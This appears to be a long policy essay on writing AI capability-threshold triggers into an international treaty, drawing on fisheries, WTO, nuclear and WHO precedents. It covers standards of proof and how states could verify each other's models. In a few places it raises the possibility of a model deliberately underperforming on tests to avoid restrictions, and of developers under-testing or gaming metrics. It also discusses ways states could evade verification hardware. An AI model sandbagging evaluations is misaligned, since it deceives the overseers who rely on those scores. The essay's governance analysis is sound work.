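Conditions can arise that a formula was never tested for, so CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* has the committee check every year for "exceptional circumstances". Examples include missing data, important new knowledge about the fish, or an estimate of young fish outside the range that covered 95% of the simulated results. If the committee finds any, it considers how severe they are and advises the commission, which decides what to do. The committee may recommend changing the quota, reviewing the formula, or only collecting more data. The rules forbid using this process for "tinkering" with a quota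 that somebody dislikes.

The committee had to use its judgment almost immediately. In 2012 an aerial survey found so few young tuna that the result was on the edge of the tested range. But the simulations had shown that the Bali Procedure could cope with a run of poor years, so the committee recommended no change to the catch and asked for further analysis. It has found exceptional circumstances in other years too, both good and bad, but has not recommended changing the quota the formula produced. After the aerial survey stopped, gene-tagging replaced it as the way to track young fish, and the commission developed a new formula that uses the gene-tagging data.

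A country that wants to depart from the formula has to show that events have gone outside the range the formula was tested on. That is much narrower than proving that a change of circumstances is "fundamental", as A would have to do under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention.

A and B could separate the argument from the rule in the same way, but they would have trouble copying the simulations. Biologists know roughly how tuna grow, breed and die, so a set of models can cover most plausible outcomes. Nobody has comparable models of AI progress. A formula tested only on the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss up to early 2026 would have met exceptional circumstances within months.

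Fisheries also leave more time to correct mistakes. An estimate of young fish takes about two years from the first tissue samples, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted only about five months. If the tuna quota turns out to be too high, the commission can lower it next time, but A and B could not recall a model's published weights.

### Which price of chicken?

World trade law has a trigger that is more like the A–B clause, because a number crossing a threshold is enough to set it off. When governments founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) in the 1990s, they agreed to replace import quotas and similar barriers on farm products with tariffs. In return, Article 5 of the WTO's Agreement on Agriculture lets a country charge an extra duty on certain products if imports rise above a set level or their price falls below one. Unlike other safeguards, this one doesn't require the country to show that the imports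 have injured its own industry.

The volume trigger compares this year's imports with the average of the last three years, adjusted for changes in consumption. The trigger level is 125% of that average if imports supply no more than 10% of the country's consumption, and 105% if they supply more than 30%. The extra duty can't exceed a third of the normal duty, and it expires at the end of the year.

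The price trigger compares the price of a shipment with the product's average price from 1986 to 1988. Even a price, which seems easy to measure because the importer has an invoice, can be disputed. When the European Communities, now part of the EU, charged extra duties on Brazilian frozen chicken, Brazil wanted the price to include the customs duty that importers already paid, and the Europeans wanted to leave it out.

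In *EC–Poultry* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, used an example to show why the choice of price measure mattered. Suppose that a shipment costs 800 including insurance and freight, that customs duty brings it to 1,200, and that the trigger price is 1,000. Nobody disputes these numbers, but Brazil's measure includes the customs duty, so the price is above the trigger and no extra duty is allowed, while the European measure excludes it, so the price is below the trigger and the extra duty is legal.

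The panel initially ruled for Brazil. It called the drafting "not a model of clarity" and decided, with one member dissenting, that the price should include duty. The Appellate Body reversed this. The text refers to the price at which goods may enter the "customs territory", and duty becomes payable only when they enter. The 1986–88 prices also left out duty, so adding it to the current price would make the comparison inconsistent. And if duty counted, countries with very high tariffs might never be able to use the safeguard, however far prices fell.

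The Europeans then lost on the size of the extra duty. Article 5 sets the duty by a schedule, based on how far the shipment's price falls below the trigger. The Europeans used a "representative price", an average drawn from several markets, unless the importer asked for the actual price and supplied the contract, invoice and other papers. They said this cut paperwork and helped prevent fraud. The Appellate Body expressed no view on whether it did, because the treaty required the price of the actual shipment.

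The choice of price could make a large difference to the duty. If a shipment costs 800 and the trigger price is 1,000, the shortfall is 20%. The schedule imposes no extra duty on the first 10% and 30% on the next part, so the extra duty is 0.3 × 100 = 30. If the calculation used a representative price of 700 instead, the extra duty would be 0.3 × 200 = 60.

The judges were strict partly because the trigger was so easy to use. Since a country didn't have to prove injury, they held that it had to meet the remaining conditions exactly. If A and B wrote a clause that depended only on a score, to avoid arguments about danger, a court would probably read every word about how to obtain the score just as strictly, and neither could fall back on a broader argument about harm. If the treaty specified tests on the model as sold, for example, B could not substitute the average score of several research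 versions, even if that were sensible.

An old threshold can also turn an emergency measure into a routine one. The price trigger was still based on 1986–88 prices long afterward, and Agritrade's *Lessons from EU poultry sector trade policy* reports that the EU has invoked the poultry safeguard permanently, although officials review it every month. Similarly, if AI models routinely scored near the maximum on a cyberattack test suite, a treaty trigger that tightens restrictions above a set score would always be met.

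In some ways the chicken dispute was far easier than an AI dispute would be. Both sides could read the same invoices and argued only about what the treaty meant, whereas A and B would probably dispute both the score and its definition. The ruling came three years after the European regulation that it partly struck down. That delay cost Brazil some money on chicken exports, but several generations of AI models could appear in the same time. Brazil could also bring its case to judges whose authority the Europeans had accepted when they joined the WTO.

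## Who decides whether the threshold was crossed, and by what standard of proof?

The A–B treaty has no equivalent of the WTO's judges to choose between the two engineering teams' scores of 52 and 41. Judging by other treaties, the decision could be made by each party for itself, a council of governments, an official with expert advisers, or a court.

| Who decides | Example | Time taken | Expertise | Exposure to politics |
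|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party | Leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | As little as the government likes | Whatever advice it chooses to take | Total |
| A council | Inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Up to 96 hours | Governments vote on data from technical staff | High |
| An official | The World Health Organization's declaration on COVID-19 | Eight days from the first meeting | A committee of specialists advises | Moderate |
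| A court | *Whaling in the Antarctic* | Almost four years | Judges hear both sides' experts | Low, once both sides have accepted the court |

### Each party judges for itself

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. Article X lets a party withdraw if it "decides" that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and describe the events. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the clause to the 1963 treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a similar clause with six months' notice.

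The word "decides" makes the treaty's withdrawal clause self-judging. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, explains that North Korea's right to leave depended on its own decision that its supreme interests were in jeopardy, not on whether its allegations against the United States were objectively true.

North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, after refusing to let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit additional sites. Bunn and Timerbaev report that it gave as its reasons an American–South Korean military exercise and the inspectors' "lack of impartiality". So North Korea treated an investigation of its own compliance as an extraordinary event. Under a clause like this, A could cite B's demand to test a suspicious model as its reason for leaving.

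North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the NPT one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it ended this suspension, which SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls a ten-year "moratorium" on the withdrawal. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*, that left the Security Council one day to respond, and the Council did nothing. Kirgis thinks North Korea broke the notice requirement but may still have left validly, because the withdrawal clause words notice as a promise, not a condition of withdrawal.

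Iran may be the next to use Article X. *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) reports that many Iranian lawmakers argue membership will "bring nothing but losses". By late November, Iran had prepared several withdrawal bills that were awaiting a decision by its leaders, according to an Iranian member of parliament cited in the Russian news report *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (RIA Novosti, 2026). A complaint about losses isn't obviously a claim about extraordinary events, but the Iranian government could restate it as one.

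### How far does good faith limit a self-judging clause?

States must perform their treaties in good faith. Kirgis thinks this duty arguably applies to a decision under Article X of the NPT, but the treaty has no mechanism for judging whether a party has acted in good faith. Good faith is a more practical limit where a court has jurisdiction. Schill and Briese, in *Self-Judging Clauses in International Dispute Settlement*, argue that a self-judging clause generally doesn't remove the court's jurisdiction, but changes how closely the court reviews the decision.

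A treaty's exact wording can determine who decides whether a condition has been met. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the United States relied on a treaty exception for measures "necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The International Court of Justice held that it had the power to decide whether the measures were necessary, because the text did not refer to what a party "considers" necessary.

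The treaty in *Djibouti v. France* (2008) let France refuse a request for legal assistance if it considered that helping was likely to harm its security or other essential interests. France refused to hand over the file on a French official's death in Djibouti. The judges said that France had very wide discretion but had to use it in good faith, and they found that it had. They still ruled against France on a smaller point, because it had not told Djibouti its reasons for refusing.

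States can try to exclude even this light review. For example, an agreement between India and Singapore makes certain security decisions "non-justiciable", so that no arbitrator may review their merits (Schill 2011, *Self Judging Clauses in International Dispute Settlement*).

Suppose the A–B treaty let a party suspend its obligations if it "considers" that a model has dangerous cyberattack abilities. If the model had solved 46 of the 100 tasks, a court would almost certainly accept A's decision. If it had solved 5 and A had no other evidence, the court might find that A was using the clause as a pretext and so not acting in good faith. The good faith requirement would not protect B if A had made an honest mistake.

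### What does a test result add if a party could leave anyway?

With a withdrawal clause like Article X in the treaty, A could leave regardless of any model's score, so an escape trigger set at 50% wouldn't keep A in the treaty after a score of 30%. The trigger would matter legally only if it gave A something extra, such as a shorter notice period or a right to suspend without leaving.

A test result could still affect how other governments responded to a withdrawal. In *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Peh and Park use North Korea as their main case and argue that inspections exposed its violations and made an international response legitimate, although inspections could not prevent it from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty or building weapons. If A left after a joint test had shown no model near the threshold, B could more easily persuade other countries that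 A had left by choice. If the test score had been 80%, B might prefer to renegotiate.

The Security Council could act too. *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* argues that the right to leave is conditional, since the Council can act against a withdrawal that could threaten international peace. Most of the Council's permanent members apparently considered North Korea's stated reasons for leaving inadequate, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. But any permanent member can veto sanctions, so the Council would be little help to B if A were a permanent member.

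### A council votes on technical data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives a council of 51 governments the power to send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion. The Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) reproduces the procedure:

1. A member requests an inspection, using data from the treaty's network of sensors, its own lawfully obtained technical information, or both.
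2. The treaty organisation's staff check the request and ask the suspected state to explain, which it must do within 72 hours.
3. The council votes within 96 hours of the request. At least 30 members must approve.
4. Inspectors arrive within six days of the request.

The two states in the dispute can join the council's discussion without voting. Since approval takes 30 votes in favour, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If 29 members supported an inspection, 12 opposed it and 10 abstained, the inspection would not happen.

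Once an inspection begins, the voting rule reverses. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all the members, or 26, vote to stop it. So the 22 reluctant governments that could have prevented an inspection are too few to end it. A and B could use a similar rule for test results, under which a finding by technical staff would take effect unless a council rejected it. Such a finding would be much harder to block than one that needed the council's approval.

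The vote decides only whether an inspection takes place. Inspectors then report what they found, and the governments on the council consider whether anyone broke the treaty. They can also consider whether the request was abusive. If it was, the text published by CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty, allows the council to suspend the requesting state's right to request more inspections. Such a penalty might discourage B from challenging every model A released.

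Nobody knows how well this would work in a real dispute, because the treaty isn't in force. Four days is very fast for a body of governments to make a decision, but an inspection can last 60 days and the council can extend it by another 70. An AI company might have replaced the model by then.

A and B would also have trouble finding neutral voters. On a council of two, the accused party could block any decision that required agreement. Scher and colleagues propose a small Executive Council, so that it could respond quickly, and a separate technical body to coordinate verification. A larger council could outvote A or B, but many of its members might depend on one of them for chips, AI services or military protection. Those members would have reasons to vote for the party they depend on, regardless of the test result.

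### An official decides on expert advice

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". WHO's rules define this as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases. A committee of specialists gives advice, but the Director-General makes the decision.

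The committee first met about COVID-19 on 22 January 2020 and was split, as Healio's *WHO delays decision on declaring an emergency over Wuhan coronavirus* (2020) reported. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he needed more information and called the members back the next day. By then China had confirmed 557 cases and the virus was spreading between people, but the committee still could not agree. According to WHO (2020), several members thought it was too early for a declaration, given its "restrictive and binary nature". The committee suggested an intermediate level of alert and offered to meet again in about ten days.

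The committee met on 30 January and agreed that the outbreak qualified, and Tedros declared an emergency the same day. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) gives 7,711 confirmed cases in China, about 14 times as many as a week earlier, and 83 in 18 other countries. Some of that rise presumably came from more testing. An independent panel later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. In its defence, WHO has pointed out that there were only nine cases and no deaths outside China when the committee first met.

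Tedros could legally have declared an emergency in 2020 despite the committee's split. In July 2022 he declared one over mpox although his advisers opposed it nine to six. The delay in 2020 therefore came partly from his choice to wait for agreement, and partly from having only one level of alert, because members who accepted that the situation was urgent could still think a full declaration was premature. Experts judging an AI model would probably hesitate in the same way if their only choices were to do nothing or to halt all training.

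An official is less exposed to politics than a council of governments, but still needs governments' cooperation. WHO's committee relied on Chinese officials for most of its information about the outbreak. When it finally recommended a declaration, it asked people to see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China". An official who ruled on A's models would similarly depend on A for access to them.

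The test-ban treaty has some protections that A and B could adopt. Its Director-General and staff may not take instructions from any government, and the Director-General serves a four-year term that is renewable once. A and B might prefer a single longer term, so that the Director-General would not have to worry about reappointment.

### Judges and conflicting experts

Judges are well protected from political pressure but usually can't assess the science themselves. *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) shows how they can decide a case without doing so. An international convention lets a country authorise the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales a year in the Southern Ocean under this rule, and Australia argued that the programme was really commercial whaling.

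Both countries called scientists, and opposing lawyers cross-examined them. The International Court of Justice held that Japan's own view of its purpose could not settle the matter. The judges considered whether the programme's design and operation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and declined to say what makes good science in general.

This let the judges rely on facts that a non-scientist can understand. Japan had not clearly explained how it chose its sample sizes, and even the expert it called admitted that its scientists hadn't always been transparent about them. Japan had given little attention to methods that didn't kill whales. In one season it caught only 103 minke whales, but it did not change its aims. The judges ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four.

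Judges could examine an AI test in much the same way. Suppose A reports a low score from a setup that discards the model's earlier reasoning, while A's company sells a version that keeps it. A judge could ask why the testers used the weaker version without needing to understand neural networks.

The WTO took a similar approach in its disputes over hormones in beef. The Europeans banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban in 1996. WTO rules required the Europeans to base the ban on an assessment of the risks. One expert estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would develop breast cancer, perhaps one of them because of hormones in meat. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that a government may act on a minority opinion from respected scientists, but it gave this estimate little weight because the expert had not based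 it on studies of hormone residues in meat.

The Europeans carried out new studies and revised the ban. A later WTO panel went through the conflicting expert opinions and rejected the European case, but the Appellate Body reversed this in 2008. It said the panel should have asked whether the European assessment had respectable scientific support and coherent reasoning, instead of trying to work out the best science for itself. The Appellate Body also objected to two of the panel's experts, who had helped prepare the international assessments that the Europeans were disputing.

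An AI tribunal would find it hard to avoid such conflicts of interest. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a developer, taken its money or helped write the tests. The expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would have faced the same difficulty.

A more basic problem is that a court asking only whether a finding is reasonable could have to accept two contradictory findings. A could reasonably find that B's model crossed the threshold while B reasonably found that it did not, as their engineers did with scores of 52 and 41. A and B would therefore need to agree whose finding the court reviews, or authorise the court to make its own.

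Courts are also slow. Australia brought its case in May 2010, and the judgment came in March 2014. The beef dispute lasted until the two sides compromised in 2009. Interim orders can be much quicker. The judges in the tuna dispute issued theirs within a month, but such an order only restrains the parties while the case continues.

A court also needs the consent of both parties. The test-ban treaty sends disputes to the International Court of Justice only if both parties agree, so a party that expects to lose can refuse. Countries can also withdraw their consent to future cases. In 2015 Japan excluded disputes about marine life from its general acceptance of the Court's authority. A and B would have to accept the court's authority in the treaty, before either knew whose model would be in dispute.

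### Who has to prove it?

In international courts, the party that asserts a fact generally has to prove it. A state that claims another state's model crossed the threshold therefore has the burden of proof, even though the other state has the model and nearly all the records. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the claim fails.

Judges can make some allowance when one state controls the evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Britain had to show that Albania knew about mines that had damaged two British warships in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the territory, though the evidence still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. A tribunal could similarly count it against a state if that state refused to hand over its test logs.

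The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. International courts rarely express it as a number, and it can be demanding. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States had to show that Iran had laid the mine that struck an American warship. It pointed out that other mines in the area had serial numbers matching known Iranian ones. The judges called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and found that the United States had not proved Iran laid the mine.

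A score can be turned into a probability if the tribunal makes an assumption about the model before the test. The simplest is that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After s successes in n tasks, the probability that the true rate is above 50% is then:

P(rate > 50%) = Σ C(n + 1, k) / 2^(n + 1), summed from k = 0 to s

C(n + 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n + 1. The result equals the chance of getting at most s heads in n + 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is about 21% for a score of 46 out of 100 and about 94% for a score of 58.

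The table applies three standards to these scores. The "clear evidence" and "cannot be ruled out" standards both use the 95% intervals calculated earlier, about 37% to 56% and 48% to 67%.

| Standard | Meaning in this example | Does 46 meet it? | Does 58 meet it? | Lowest score that does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | The probability is above 50% | No | Yes | 51 |
| Clear evidence | The whole interval is above 50% | No | No | 60 |
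| Cannot be ruled out | Some of the interval is above 50% | Yes | Yes | 41 |

If A and B agree on a threshold of 50%, the standard of proof can move it in practice to 41% or 60%. The standard also determines which mistakes they will make. A model with a true success rate of 45%, which is below the threshold, would set off the trigger about 82% of the time under "cannot be ruled out", 13% under "more likely than not", and 0.2% under "clear evidence". A model with a true rate of 55% should set it off, but would fail to do so about 82% of the time under "clear evidence".

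The parties could still argue about what the words mean. "Clear evidence" could just as sensibly mean a probability of 90%, in which case a score of 58 would be enough. They could also disagree about how likely a model was to be over the line before it was tested. If a tribunal believed that only one model in ten was over the line, the probability after a score of 58 would be about 65% instead of 94%, and a model would have to score 57 instead of 51 to meet "more likely than not".

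These figures account only for chance. If the evaluators made too little effort or the model held back, the probability that a model scoring 46 has crossed the threshold could be well above 21%.

### What would the determination body need to see?

To address those doubts, the body would need much more than a score, but nearly everything it might ask for is information that one of the parties wants to keep secret.

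| What the body needs | What it could settle | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed copy of the model | Whether the evaluators tested the right version | The weights, which would let a thief run the model |
| A version without safety training | Whether refusals hid an ability | A tool for attackers |
| Full logs, including failed runs and hidden reasoning | Whether the model cheated and how many attempts it had | Material that rivals could use to train their own models |
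| Training data and records | Whether test questions had leaked | The developer's methods and sources |
| The tasks and the grading software | Whether the test was faulty | Unused questions, some of them about weapons |

The first step has to be sealing a copy of the model as it was at the time of the dispute. A developer can retrain a model in days, and without that copy nobody could repeat the test that caused the dispute.

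*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three difficulties when one country evaluates another's model: making sure the evaluators have the correct model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the evaluation effective. For the first two, it suggests a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only approved software and hides the data inside it.

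In a dispute, A could load its encrypted model into this environment and B could load its encrypted test, after both parties had inspected and approved the program that runs the test on the model. The chip would produce a signed code computed from the model's files, and inspectors could compare it with the code for the model that A trained or sells. If everything worked, B would learn the score without seeing the weights, and A would not see the questions.

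But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, which is what A and B would fear. A sealed test would also make a suspicious result harder to investigate, because if the test released only the score, nobody could tell whether the model had cheated. And evaluators who wanted to try a new prompt or tool might need A's approval for each change, so A could slow them down.

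Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for ways to avoid relying on any single device. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure such things as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

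Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology and could start fairly soon, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they can keep quiet. The chip-based methods and separate monitoring devices could give stronger assurance, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are confident that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. That may be true for companies under one government's authority well before it is for two rival states.

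Until the hardware is ready, A and B could compensate with more physical access. Scher and Thiergart think data centre inspections can often replace the technical methods that don't exist yet. For example, inspectors from both countries might run the disputed test together in a guarded building, on computers with no outside connection. They would learn more about A's model than they would from a sealed chip, so A would have to trust the inspectors instead of the chip.

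The test-ban treaty contains a compromise that would suit such an inspection. The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to the inspection, but it may not use that right to hide a violation. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show compliance another way. It also has 48 hours to comment on the draft report and identify information it thinks should not circulate. A could use the same right to keep its training methods out of the report, but the inspectors would still need to read enough of the logs to know how the model got its score.

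## How can a trigger clause be written to survive a dispute?

However much access the inspectors get, each government will run its tests with the legal consequences in mind. A government gains by testing its own models weakly under a tightening trigger, because a high score would force it to pause. An escape trigger frees it from the limits when a model scores high, so it gains by producing a high score or alleging that another government already has.

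Alaga and Schuett warn that developers who test their own models can keep them below a danger threshold, deliberately or not. Suppose A would lose 10 units from a pause and 30 from B's sanctions if B proved under-testing. On average, A gains by under-testing unless B has more than a one-in-three chance of proving it. B's chance may well be lower, because A can defend a weak test setup as the standard one. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) suggests that the model itself might also deliberately underperform to avoid the restrictions that a high score brings.

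The incentives also depend on who is ahead. If A leads, its models will reach the threshold first, so A has the stronger reason to under-test. B has a strong reason to test A's models as hard as it can, and might even want its own model to fail. Alaga and Schuett point out that if each developer hires its own auditor, and one failed audit stops all of them, a developer that is behind may try to trigger a pause to catch up.

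An escape trigger mostly reverses these positions. A has a lead to exploit and is most likely to own the high-scoring model, so it would claim that the threshold was crossed. B wants A to stay bound, so it would dispute the claim. But B could also want to leave out of fear. Wagman argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. If B thinks A's low scores are fake, it may look for any high score that would let it leave the treaty.

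### Why leaving should cost something

Trade negotiators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A government that agrees to cut tariffs can't foresee when one of its industries will demand protection, so most trade agreements contain an escape clause that lets governments break the rules temporarily. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) argues that such a clause works only if using it carries a penalty. Without one, governments use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little, but if the penalty is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement altogether.

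In the model, a government compares its gain from breaking the rules this year with k, the cost of using the escape clause. If k equals an upper limit, K, the government is indifferent between paying to escape and breaking the agreement for good. If k is below K, the government complies when its gain is less than k, and otherwise pays, escapes for a time and then returns.

Suppose escape is worth 1 to A in an ordinary year and 5 after a real surprise, such as a sudden jump in what models can do. If escape has a cost of 3, A stays in the treaty in ordinary years, because it would lose 2 by escaping. After a surprise it escapes and gains 2. Any cost between 1 and 5 has the same effect, as long as it is below K. If K is 4 and the treaty sets the cost at 4.5, A would gain 0.5 by escaping after a surprise but 1 by breaking the treaty for good, so it breaks the treaty.

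B doesn't need to know whether the surprise was real, because A's willingness to pay is evidence that it was. No court has to enforce the payment, because being seen to pay preserves A's reputation as a country that keeps agreements.

The trade record supports the idea that governments use an escape clause less when doing so carries penalties. Under the old rules for world trade, exporters hurt by a government's use of the escape clause could demand compensation or retaliate, and governments used the clause only about 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They turned far more often to antidumping duties, a cheaper form of protection, which Rosendorff and Milner count at over 2,000 cases since 1970. A and B should expect the same kind of substitution. If suspending the limits is burdensome but leaving the whole treaty takes only three months' notice, a party that wants to be free of the limits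 will leave.

AI differs from trade in two ways that matter here. Rosendorff and Milner study two identical countries, and say that unequal ones would want different costs. If escape is worth 4 to the leading state in an ordinary year and 1 to the trailing state, a cost of 3 deters only the trailing state. Their model also assumes that a country returns to the same situation after an escape. A year of extra steel tariffs barely changes which country is ahead, but a year of unlimited training might give A a lead that makes the treaty worthless to it. An AI treaty should therefore limit what a party may do during an escape, as well as impose a cost for escaping.

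The right cost may also change over time. Larsen, Lifland and Westover point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that unused methods accumulate when a limit stops developers from training stronger models but not from finding better methods. A developer that later breaks the limit can improve very quickly. If this raised the value of escape in an ordinary year, which starts at 1, by 0.5 each year, a cost of 3 would stop deterring A after four years.

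### What a disputed test does to that cost

So far we have assumed that A knows whether the surprise is real. In practice, both governments may have to infer this from a test that is sometimes wrong. Suppose real surprises happen in one year out of ten, and A knows only whether the test has raised an alarm. The value of escape is then an average of 5 and 1, weighted by the chance that the surprise is real.

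| Accuracy of the test | Chance that an alarm is right | Value of escape after an alarm | Value of escape without one | Costs that separate the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5 | 1 | 1 to 5 |
| 90% | 50% | 3 | 1.05 | 1.05 to 3 |
| 70% | 21% | 1.82 | 1.18 | 1.18 to 1.82 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.40 | 1.40 | None |

With a perfect test, the drafters could badly misjudge the right cost and still choose one that worked. If the test were right 70% of the time, they would have to hit a narrow range, and about four in five of the escapes they allowed would follow false alarms. A cost of 3, which worked well before, would now prevent all escapes, including justified ones.

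A could also know more than B about its own model. In that case the cost would still distinguish the cases, but B might not believe that it did. If a treaty waived the cost after a high score, A would have an incentive to produce one.

Another approach is to penalize only the claims that an arbitrator rejects. *Trade skirmishes safeguards* (Beshkar, 2010) models the WTO's judges as an impartial arbitrator who is right more often than not. If A loses 1.5 when the arbitrator rejects its claim, and the arbitrator is right 90% of the time, A expects to lose 1.35 by making a false claim, which is more than the 1 it would gain. It expects to lose only 0.15 by making an honest claim, much less than a fixed penalty of 3.

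This depends heavily on the arbitrator's accuracy, though. Once accuracy falls below two thirds, A's expected penalty for a false claim is less than 1, so the claim becomes worth making. A bigger penalty would help, but in Beshkar's model the rules of retaliation limit its size, and in an AI treaty a very big one might lead A to leave. Beshkar finds that when the arbitrator is too inaccurate, the best agreement applies the same tariff whatever the arbitrator finds.

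He also argues that an accurate court should lean towards the country claiming an emergency, while an inaccurate one should lean towards the country objecting to that escape from the limits. Current AI tests are much closer to the inaccurate case, so a doubtful claim should not release a party from the limits.

### How much evidence for each consequence?

The A–B clause could set a different standard of evidence for each step instead of using a score of 50 for everything. It could open a review when the tests can't rule out that a model is over the threshold, require a pause when the model is more likely than not to be over it, and allow an escape only on clear evidence. The main objection is that danger may grow faster than evidence, and the model stays in use while the parties collect enough results to justify a pause. That risk is real, but if weak evidence could force a pause, both governments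 would probably abandon the clause after a few false alarms. I would therefore keep the graded standards and shorten the time between the steps.

Because the tested party holds nearly all the records, the clause should include a presumption. Once A's model scores above the level for a pause, the treaty would presume that it is over the threshold unless A shows otherwise. But nobody else may be able to check A's best evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of part of an Anthropic risk report, notes that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, but a rival government would want to see the material for itself. A should therefore be able to rebut the presumption only with evidence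 that the determination body can examine.

The presumption should apply only against the party that built the model. Otherwise a party could build a strong model, point to its score and claim the right to escape its treaty obligations.

### Making the score harder to dispute

A trigger clause would be harder to game if it relied on several independent measures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, advises policymakers to supplement capability thresholds with other evidence, such as whether outsiders can audit a developer's safety claims. It finds no universal threshold in the research it reviews. Compute alone would not be enough because it misses some harmful systems and catches harmless ones, as *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues.

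The difficulty is how to combine the measures. Suppose A and B have three, each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures agree | 73% | 0.1% |
| Any one is enough | 99.9% | 27% |
| Two of the three agree | 97% | 3% |

A two-out-of-three rule looks excellent only because of the assumption about errors. If all three measures rely on records from A's laboratory, one false record could make all three wrong. The most useful second measure doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log what all their chips are doing and that an outside auditor check the logs. The logs can show that an untested model exists, but they can't show that a model is dangerous, so they shouldn't count as one of the measures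 on that question.

Setting the trigger below the danger level would allow for whatever the evaluators missed, but the margin might have to be large, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. Synopticon Research (2026), a small research site, compared 64 pairs of results in which the same model was given the same test with different software around it. The median difference was 15.6 percentage points, and one pair in ten differed by 37 or more. To cover nine cases in ten, A and B would have to lower a trigger from 50 to 13, which would catch many harmless models.

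A point also doesn't always represent the same amount of ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale on which each step represents an equal improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. On the curve that linked the old and new test suites, lowering a threshold from 20 to 10 gives up twice as much capability as lowering it from 50 to 40. A modest margin makes sense for starting a review, which is a small burden, but is hard to justify for a pause.

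A and B could use joint calibration to measure how much of a disagreement comes from their methods. Before the treaty took effect, both teams would test the same open-weight models. If A's engineers scored them nine points higher on average than B's did, most of the 11-point gap between 52 and 41 would probably come from the teams' different methods rather than from the disputed model.

Calibration is even more important for pretraining loss. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and makes its models look closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two models predict words equally well, with a loss of 1.05 per word. If the first uses 1.5 tokens per word and the second uses 1.75, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.60. A treaty limit of 0.65 would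 allow the first model and stop the second.

Secrecy is the obstacle to calibration. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Each team would probably hold back its best methods. Calibration would still be worth doing because it would reveal ordinary differences in grading and software, which may be most of the problem.

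An attacker can exceed a fixed elicitation budget, and company frameworks have not solved this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework half marks on this point because the company promises prompt engineering, further training and tools without showing that they match what an attacker would try. A treaty can reduce the problem by treating the budget as a minimum. Evaluators would then have to put in at least that much effort before a model could pass, and a higher score that they can reproduce would count regardless of the effort it took.

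The evaluators should also do some of the elicitation themselves. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to recover abilities the developer has hidden. They concede that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. For example, a company might have a good engineering reason to change how it divides text into tokens, but the change could also lower the model's apparent ability.

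### What happens while the parties argue?

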